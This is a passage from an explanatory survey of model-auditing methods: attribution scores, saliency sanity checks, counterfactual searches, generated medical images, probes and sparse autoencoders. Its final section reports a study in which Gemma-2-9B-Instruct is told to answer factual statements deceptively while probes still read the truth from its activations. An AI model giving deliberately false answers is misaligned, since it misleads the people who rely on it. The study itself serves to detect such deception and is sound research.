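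For a linear model, the interventional score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the factor's coefficient and μᵢ its average. Chen and colleagues tested interventional and observational scores on a model that predicts who will default on a loan. They let hypothetical applicants set up to ten of their highest-scoring factors to the average, and found that the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. The formula guarantees this result. Setting a factor to its average changes a linear model's output by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), so the interventional ranking always puts the most effective changes first. The test does confirm that observational scores would lead some applicants to change factors the model ignores.

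The case for observational scores comes from biology. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to ones the model had ignored, which is useful to a scientist looking for genes to test in the laboratory. But the researchers got similar results with interventional scores when they trained a different kind of linear model, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. This second approach took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

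So an investigator who wants to know what a bank's model relies on should use the interventional version, which Chen and colleagues also recommend for most work that aims to explain a model. Observational scores are closer to Adler and colleagues' measure of indirect influence, and a high score on either one doesn't prove that the model relies on the input.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which fills in the missing factors according to a diagram of what causes what. As with CAFÉ, the result depends on the diagram. Model A's scores are 0.30 and 0.20 if postcode affects income, and 0.50 and 0 if income affects postcode or something else determines both.

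Readers of a published SHAP analysis should check which version it used. Lundberg and Lee defined the observational version in 2017 but calculated the interventional one because it was easier. The names can also be misleading, since *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) classifies several earlier papers the opposite way from Chen and colleagues.

### The tag on the horse photographs

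For years researchers compared object-recognition programs on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. The two programs did almost equally well on photographs of horses, with average precision (a measure of accuracy) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

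The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the model's output. At each stage it splits a unit's score among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, until every pixel has a share. The pixels' shares add up to the output. The neural network's high-scoring pixels lay on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a small tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source.

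About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the images were collected automatically from the website Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried one. Testing the classifier's accuracy couldn't have exposed the problem, because the test photographs had the tags too.

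Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's decision hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from car to horse. These paired input tests prove that the classifier relied on the tag. The researchers had used the attribution map to decide what to edit, which would otherwise have been difficult in a picture with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

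Looking through maps one by one is slow, so they also wrote a program, SpRAy, that sorts them into groups with similar patterns. It found four ways the classifier recognised horses: by the horse and rider, by the tag in upright pictures, by the tag in wide pictures, and by the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. It also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. Some aeroplane photographs had strips added along the edges to make them square, and the network had learned to use the plain blue strips as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps for all 20 kinds of object by eye. Changing how they filled in the strips strongly affected the network's output.

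### Maps of models that have learned nothing

A convincing saliency map may reflect the picture more than the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map hardly changes, it can't be evidence of what the model learned.

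Gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the slopes at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the test. It produces crisp, attractive pictures, but they stayed almost the same after every learned weight was destroyed. They looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a trained model.

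Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. A viewer could still make out a bird in the maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar if the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The scores therefore depend on the model much more than the look of the maps suggests. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which adds the picture's own structure to the map.

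*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compares a network trained to name the digit with one trained to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object relevant to each network's task and differed visibly from those of a random network, even with guided backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original checks and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights, though results also varied with the randomisation procedure.

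The objection shows that guided backpropagation isn't useless everywhere. The failed checks still matter, though, because an analyst looking at a picture of a single object can't tell a trained network's map from a random network's. Passing the checks isn't enough either, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead people about which factors changed the output.

### When methods disagree

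Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one method scored a bankruptcy as contributing to the refusal and another scored it as weighing against the refusal.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Their measures included feature agreement, which is the share of the top k inputs that two lists have in common, and rank agreement, which counts an input only if it has the same place in both lists. On a model that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement over the 11 highest-scoring words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the pixel rankings of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture)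 had a correlation of 0.001, but LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when the researchers scored larger patches of each picture instead of pixels.

Their feature agreement scores for COMPAS data look more reassuring, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven inputs. Any two such lists must share at least three inputs, and random lists would share 3.6 on average, so a score of 0.7 would be no better than chance.

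Much of the disagreement comes from methods that measure different things correctly. For the high–high applicant, the calculations above give:

| Method | Model A: income, postcode | Model B: income, postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor (baseline both low) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley (baseline both low) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley, interventional | 0.5, 0 | 0.225, 0.225 |
| Shapley, observational | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.225, 0.225 |
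| LIME (10% chance of switching each factor) | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Gradient (smooth version) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients (baseline both low) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Scoring methods can rank inputs differently even when the scores are calculated correctly and the model is linear. If the output is 2x₁ + x₂ and a person has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the gradient scores are 2 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 2 and 4, so x₂ ranks first. Krishna and colleagues found this split on COMPAS data. Gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

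Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same difference in a network that plays Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against a wall of bricks. Relevance propagation highlighted the ball, while the gradient map highlighted the area around it, where altering the picture would have changed the network's output most.

An analyst can in principle settle a disagreement between methods by deciding what she wants to know, but few do. Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who worked or did research in machine learning, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Some of the disagreement between methods may also be error, since sampling methods are approximate, although the researchers used large samples to limit this.

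*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different scoring methods agree about it. The builder can adjust how much the methods agree. This could spare a company some confusion, but it doesn't help an investigator examining a finished model. Two methods can also agree and both be misleading.

### No better than guessing

Many people read a positive score as a sign that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the input doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues quote, for example, a study of cancer trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on patients' survival.

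A Shapley score of zero can be badly wrong, as the earlier loan model shows. That model approves only people whose income and postcode don't match, so it refuses both the high–high applicant and the low–low baseline. If income comes first in the Shapley calculation, it turns a refusal into an approval and scores 1. If it comes second, it turns an approval back into a refusal and scores −1. Income therefore averages zero, and so does postcode, even though switching either one would reverse the applicant's decision.

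Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is a general problem for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, it scores each input as if that input's function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

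A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a bank's score depends only on income, the applicant earns 50,000, and the baseline is someone who earns 20,000. Two models both give a score of 590 at 20,000 and 600 at 50,000. In the first, the score rises from 595 at 45,000 to 605 at 55,000. In the second, it falls from 605 at 45,000 to 595 at 55,000. By completeness, income gets an attribution of 600 − 590 = 10 in both models. A small raise would increase the applicant's score in the first model and decrease it in the second, so she can't tell from the attribution whether a raise would help.

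The theorem covers any such question about how the output responds to one input within a chosen distance of the applicant. Suppose a user decides between two possible responses, such as rising and falling, by looking only at the scores. Her specificity is the probability that she accepts the first when it is true, and her sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

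specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives one half for each and meets this limit exactly, so using the scores is not guaranteed to do better than chance.

The theorem assumes that the input can take a range of values around the applicant's, and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood she is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain any local response combined with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. For linear models, which don't, the scores do reveal the response. The theorem also doesn't cover models A and B, because their inputs have only two values.

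The theorem concerns the worst case, and real training may rarely produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined simpler curves and trained models. For a family of very simple curves, axⁿ − x with a random a, they showed that under mild conditions the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They tested whether the scores could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input, usually within a tenth of the input's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

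The image tests are less informative than the tabular ones about how people use attribution, because they treated single pixels as factors. The horse tag covered many pixels, and the researchers removed all of them. That change is much larger than the small neighbourhood the theorem covers, so their success doesn't contradict it. The theorem also doesn't cover gradients and LIME, which are not complete and linear, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for observational SHAP but haven't proved one.

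Nor does the theorem prevent anyone from finding the answer by running the model. Suppose the investigator knows a limit L on how steeply the output can change, and wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. If she tries n random values of one input, Bilodeau and colleagues show that she can avoid false alarms entirely and have this probability of detecting the effect:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

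With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a researcher a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises sharply when factors matter only in combination, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten inputs together. That many runs is feasible for many models, but a limit on steepness is hard to find for a model she can't inspect.

### Attribution on language models

When researchers apply these methods to a language model, the explanation depends on which output they explain and which parts of the input they score. A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it has no single output to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that an analyst could explain the probability of one token, the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct. She could assign scores to tokens, sentences, documents or the developer's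 standing instructions.

A further difficulty with language models is that their own words become part of their input. Suppose a model writes to an applicant, "Unfortunately, we have to refuse your loan." When it produces "refuse", its input already includes "Unfortunately", which may well get the highest score. That score correctly explains why "refuse" came next, but not what in her application led to the refusal. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls it the self-attribution fallacy to treat the first explanation as the second, and finds that the same method produces different scores depending on which one the analyst is looking for.

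Token scores also work much better for some factors than for others. They can identify a single word that names an applicant's religion, but a formal tone depends on many words together, so an analyst who suspects that tone matters still has to rewrite the letter and run the model again.

Computation, access and data format limit the choice of method. Integrated Gradients needs many passes through the model for each explanation, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues is too much computation for a model with a trillion weights. Outsiders seldom have the weights, so they usually can't compute gradients. Shapley values need only inputs and outputs, but *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that they suit tables better than free text, because current versions require standard answer formats or known correct answers.

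Researchers with access to the weights have kept improving the gradient methods. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure how each token affects a chosen word, the whole range of likely next words, or the model's uncertainty. They tested the scores on six language models by removing tokens and checking how the predictions changed. Two of their measures clearly beat older gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, removing tokens leaves broken sentences, so these tests have the same problem with unrealistic inputs.

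*From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) applies AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for language models, to find which parts of a long prompt matter when a model designs optimisation algorithms. ELIA, a tool described in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), shows heatmaps produced by gradients, Integrated Gradients and removing tokens, and has a second language model explain them in words. The explanations make the heatmaps easier to read, but somebody has to check them.

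Some researchers now score parts of the model instead of parts of the prompt. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which internal components it can mask while preserving the model's behaviour. In a comparison that included grammar and arithmetic tasks, it outscored both Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP on all ten combinations of task and model.

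## Searching for inputs that reverse a decision

When a bank turns down a loan application, the applicant usually wants to know what would have got her the loan. A computer can start from the refused application and search for a similar applicant whom the model would approve. The differences between the two applicants show what would have changed the decision. A paired input test covers only the factors an investigator thought of changing, but this search doesn't require anyone to guess the factor first. It can also show how much more the applicant would need to earn, which an attribution score for income does not.

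### The nearest approved applicant

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations routinely tell people what change would have reversed a decision about them. They call this a counterfactual explanation. In their example, someone with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that £45,000 would have been enough.

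The search is similar to training, except that the program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It looks for the altered applicant x′ that makes this quantity smallest:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f is the model, y′ is the output she wants, and d is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

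Somebody has to decide how to measure distance, for instance whether £10,000 more income is a bigger change than four more years in a job. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the amount that the factor typically varies in the population, then add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor k, which is how far a typical person is from the median.

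Suppose a bank computes a score of 400 + 4 × income in thousands + 10 × years in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 600. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for four years scores 560. Let the median absolute deviations be £10,000 and four years. If the program raises only her income, by t thousand, it has to minimise λ(40 − 4t)² + t/10, and the best t leaves her 0.0125/λ points short of 600. With λ = 0.001 she is still 12.5 points short, and with λ = 0.01 only 1.25, which is why λ has to grow. In the end she needs £10,000 more. But the program could equally well have changed something else:

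| Altered applicant | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earns £40,000, four years in the job | 600 | 1 |
| Earns £30,000, eight years in the job | 600 | 1 |
| Earns £35,000, six years in the job | 600 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

A bank could truthfully tell a rejected loan applicant that her income was too low or that she hadn't been in her job long enough, if changing either would reverse the decision. Which change is nearest depends on how the program measures distance. If it divides each change by how much that factor varies in the population, the two changes might tie at a distance of 1. In a population where incomes vary twice as much, the same change in income has a distance of only 0.5 and becomes the single nearest answer, although the model is the same. If the program squares the changes before adding them, a combination of smaller changes to both factors is nearest instead. Wachter and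 colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

The applicant may also find the advice useless. If she gets her raise by moving to another employer, her years in the job return to zero and her score to 560. Wachter and colleagues leave out such links between factors because an accurate causal diagram is hard to build and to explain to the public.

A nearest counterfactual shows that the model relies on every factor it changes. If undoing one of the changes left the decision reversed, the result would be a nearer counterfactual. The search is therefore good at finding redundant factors. For example, the nearest refusal for Model B's high–high applicant has both factors set to low. In practice, a search can stop at a counterfactual that isn't the nearest, so it is worth undoing each change separately and rerunning the model.

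A factor that the search leaves unchanged may still affect the model's predictions. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they then searched for the nearest input for which the network predicted an average grade. For both Black students, the search changed their race to white and raised their exam scores. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score, so someone who saw only those three results could have concluded that the network ignored race.

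The choice of distance mattered here too. For one white student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the program lowered the exam score to 34 and left the grade average unchanged. When the researchers used plain squared distance instead, it lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. It also gave another student an impossible grade average of 8.4.

### Changes too small to see

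The same search often gives useless answers for photographs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A linear classifier might multiply each of them by either 0.001 or −0.001 and add up the results. If the numbers range from 0 to 1, shifting each by 0.01 in the right direction changes the output by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5. That could easily reverse a decision, though a person would probably not notice the difference between the two pictures.

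An adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an image that alters how a model classifies it. Wachter and colleagues describe it as a counterfactual "by a different name", since a counterfactual is also the smallest change that alters the classification. The perturbation proves that the output depends on the changed pixels, but it doesn't identify a factor that anyone could describe, such as a copyright tag. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so a search has to stay within that space as well as close to the original.

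Feature visualisation, which needs no original picture, runs into the same difficulty. The program usually starts from random noise and searches for the image x that gives one class, say "horse", the highest value of

f_horse(x) − R(x)

R penalises images that don't look like photographs. Without this penalty, the program tends to produce noise that the model confidently classifies as a horse. If the model had learned to rely on a copyright tag, a search with the penalty might produce a picture with traces of lettering, which would give a researcher a hypothesis to test. But the picture that produces the highest output may be unlike any the model receives in use. In the credit example, the highest score belongs to someone with an unlimited income who never changes jobs. Each search also produces only one picture, whereas the horse classifier described earlier had four different ways of recognising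 a horse.

### Redrawing chest X-rays

Researchers can keep the pictures realistic by training a generative adversarial network. One part, the generator, redraws pictures, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. As the two train against each other, the generator produces more realistic pictures.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used this method in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021) to study neural networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several groups had reported excellent results with such networks, but they had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources would predict the disease.

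The researchers built a similar training set, with 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They built a second set from hospitals in one region of Spain. DeGrave gives the fuller results in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024). He measured accuracy as the chance that a network scores a random positive X-ray above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained on the first set scored 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.76 on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish set fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when he tested them on the first set.

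This suggests that the networks relied on something peculiar to their sources. To find out what it was, the researchers examined attribution maps and trained two generators, one to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and one to do the reverse. The generators changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease. They also added or removed the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and changed the brightness along the image's edges.

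These generators learned from the X-rays without using the COVID-19 networks, so their pictures show differences that a network could use, but not whether any network uses them. The researchers then ran the networks on the redrawn X-rays and reliably got the opposite classification. Together, the changes were therefore enough to reverse the decision, but the reversal might have come from changes to the lungs, the letters, or both.

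They distinguished between these possibilities by editing X-rays by hand. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to almost one half. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised it more. For the positive X-ray, the probability fell from 99.995% to 98.8%, a larger drop than any random swap caused but not enough to reverse the decision. In another negative X-ray, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where positive X-rays tended to show them, and the probability rose from about one in 76,000 to one in 120. Tests on a random sample of X-rays confirmed both effects.

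The researchers cropped the X-rays to remove the markers, which were one shortcut, and retrained the networks, but they did no better on the other hospitals' X-rays. DeGrave thinks this was most likely because there were many redundant shortcuts, so a network that lost one could learn another. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available collection, differed in sharpness and contrast. Someone comparing redrawn X-rays by eye could easily miss such differences.

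### Five skin classifiers and two dermatologists

For their next audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained the generators against the classifiers themselves. They studied five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. They extracted the model files for two of them from the installation packages of phone apps. The other three were academic models or reproductions of well-known ones.

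The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two kinds of picture: ordinary photographs and images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Each generator had to produce a realistic picture, obtain a chosen output from the classifier, and keep enough of the original for the program to reconstruct it. The researchers lowered the weight on the reconstruction requirement from 100, the value in an earlier method, to 3 because they wanted visible differences. The pictures were therefore not the nearest ones that would reverse the decision.

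For each original picture, the generator made a benign version and a malignant version. Comparing the two cancels out changes that the generator makes to every picture, as with the double rewriting of text. The researchers also had the discriminator compare redrawn pictures with real pictures of any kind. In the earlier method, it compared each redrawn picture with real pictures that had received the same classification, which could encourage the generator to add features that are merely correlated with that classification.

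Two dermatologists then described the differences without knowing which version was which or which classifier was involved. They worked from 192 originals, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers. At first they typed whatever they noticed. The researchers later turned these descriptions into a list, which the dermatologists could still add to.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the spot, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. It usually pushed the classification towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. The dermatologists also noted differences in the hair and grooves of the surrounding skin, and in how pink the whole picture was. In photographs, darker surrounding skin was associated with the malignant version, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin. The generators couldn't separate skin tone from lighting, so the researchers don't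 know which one affected the classifiers. Either could lead to worse results for patients with dark skin.

Colour was one of the few factors that the researchers could change on its own. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images lowered one classifier's melanoma score and raised the score from one of the phone apps, as the generated pairs had suggested. This match is good evidence that the method can find real factors. The test also shows that counting how often dermatologists noted a factor is a poor way to rank its importance. They had noted pinkness most often for the competition-style classifier, in 42% of its pairs, but a different classifier, DeepDerm, responded most strongly to the colour shift, and its score fell by 0.17.

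The researchers could not reliably edit most of the other factors separately, such as an irregular network of pigment. Those findings therefore depend on the generator having changed only what affects the classifier. When the researchers retrained generators from scratch, the same factors differed between the two versions of each image, so the findings are less likely to be an accident of training.

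### Telling the classifier from the generator

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that a picture redrawn by a generator may reflect the classifier's decision rule, the generator's model of a normal picture, or an artefact of the search. The paper's method instead uses the regions that matter to the classifier to build a nearby picture with the other classification. This removes the generator as a source of confusion, but a less realistic picture may be harder for a doctor to interpret.

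Realistic images aren't enough to show what a classifier relies on, either. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), six radiologists assessed 100 generated mammograms. The researchers chose not to compare the classifier's predictions on matched pairs because they thought this would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

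The closest recent counterpart to the skin audit is *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which examines models that process both images and text. The researchers erased the diseased area from some images and made control edits elsewhere in others. If a model's answer changes just as much after a control edit, the model may be responding to traces of editing rather than to the missing disease. Two trainee physicians also assessed 128 shuffled images, 32 each of untouched disease, erased disease, control edits and healthy tissue. This design gives stronger evidence about one factor than a pair of freely redrawn pictures does, but the researchers must choose the factor in advance.

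Even a careful search can leave most of a model's performance unexplained. Researchers used a framework called DREAM, which combines generated images with other methods, to look for the signals behind models' surprising ability to predict race from chest X-rays and sex from images of skin. They then estimated how much each signal contributed. According to a Stanford list of publications, the signals they found explained about 42% of the performance on skin images and only about 15% on X-rays.

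## Measuring and altering a model's internal activity

Besides comparing inputs with outputs, an investigator with white-box access can record a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. She can also overwrite some of them and let the network finish. Finding a factor in the activations doesn't prove that the rest of the network uses it. Overwriting the activations can test this, but researchers have sometimes skipped that step.

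### Activations and probes

A language model starts with a list of numbers for each token and passes it through a series of layers, each of which reads the list and adds to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this as

zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here zₗ is the list after layer l. The attention part of the layer adds aₗ, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Another part, the MLP, adds mₗ, which it computes from this token's list alone. The model turns the final list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

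One can picture each list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Concepts often correspond roughly to directions in this space. For example, activations for texts about women may lie further along a certain direction than those for texts about men.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a loan model's activations contain the applicant's postcode. She runs the model on several thousand applications, saves the activations h at one layer, and labels each with the true postcode. She then trains a probe, usually a linear one, which computes w·h + b and predicts a high postcode if the result is positive, and tests it on new applications. In the earlier loan example, guessing the postcode from income is right 90% of the time, so the probe is evidence that the activations contain the postcode, rather than just income, only if its accuracy is above 90%.

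A probe can also do well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, so that "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

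| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained a tenth of a point on the real task, but it could also memorise almost any labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that when selectivity is that low, nobody can tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something else. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer simply because it makes each word easier to recognise.

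*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether testing a probe on random labels isolates what the probe itself has learned. The paper's probe predicted random labels with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, which is the gap between these two accuracies, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

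Some researchers now design their controls to rule out the shortcut that most concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a model's activations from one point in its reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Copying works more often from early points than from late ones, so a probe could succeed by recognising the position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

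### Removing what the probe found

A probe that passes every control still shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the information from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, and checked whether the model got worse at its task.

The researchers first trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech. For each direction u that the probe used, they removed the component of the activation h along u, replacing h with h − (h·u)u. They then trained another probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

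Removing so many directions could damage BERT whatever information they contained. The researchers therefore compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
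| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify where phrases start and end from BERT's internal activity much more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time. Yet removing this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt them badly, far more than removing random directions did.

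Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but their evidence for this is weaker. They removed nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When they gave BERT the correct grammatical labels back and retrained the final stage, its accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

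The finding about phrases also depends on the setting. In those tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. The researchers also point out that an earlier layer may already have used the information. They report almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal, but they had only six properties to compare. The phrase results alone show that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

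### Splitting activations into features

A probe tests for a property the researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits activations into parts without being given any properties to look for. It is a second neural network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a direction, or feature, and fᵢ is its strength. There may be thousands of features, but training pushes most strengths to zero for any given input. Researchers can label a feature, for example as "legal language", by reading the texts in which it is strongest. They can also subtract fᵢdᵢ from the activation to see what the model does without that feature. The sum is only approximate, however, and a feature with a convincing label may not affect the model's behaviour.

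Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features a probe responds to with those a model uses. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A probe on the model's activations still separated true statements from false ones, scoring a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time.

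They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction. They also ranked them by how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changed with each feature. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, though chance alone would give fewer than one. The researchers then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many of the model's answers flipped:

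| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Steepest effect on the answer | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Close to the probe's direction and strongly active | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features closest to the probe's direction had a large effect on the probe but only a modest one on the model. Yet removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so that direction captures something the model uses. Picking out individual features by their alignment with the probe, without considering how active they are, would be a mistake. The gap was also smaller in a stricter test, in which the researchers chose features using half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers,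 and removing those that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 8.5%.

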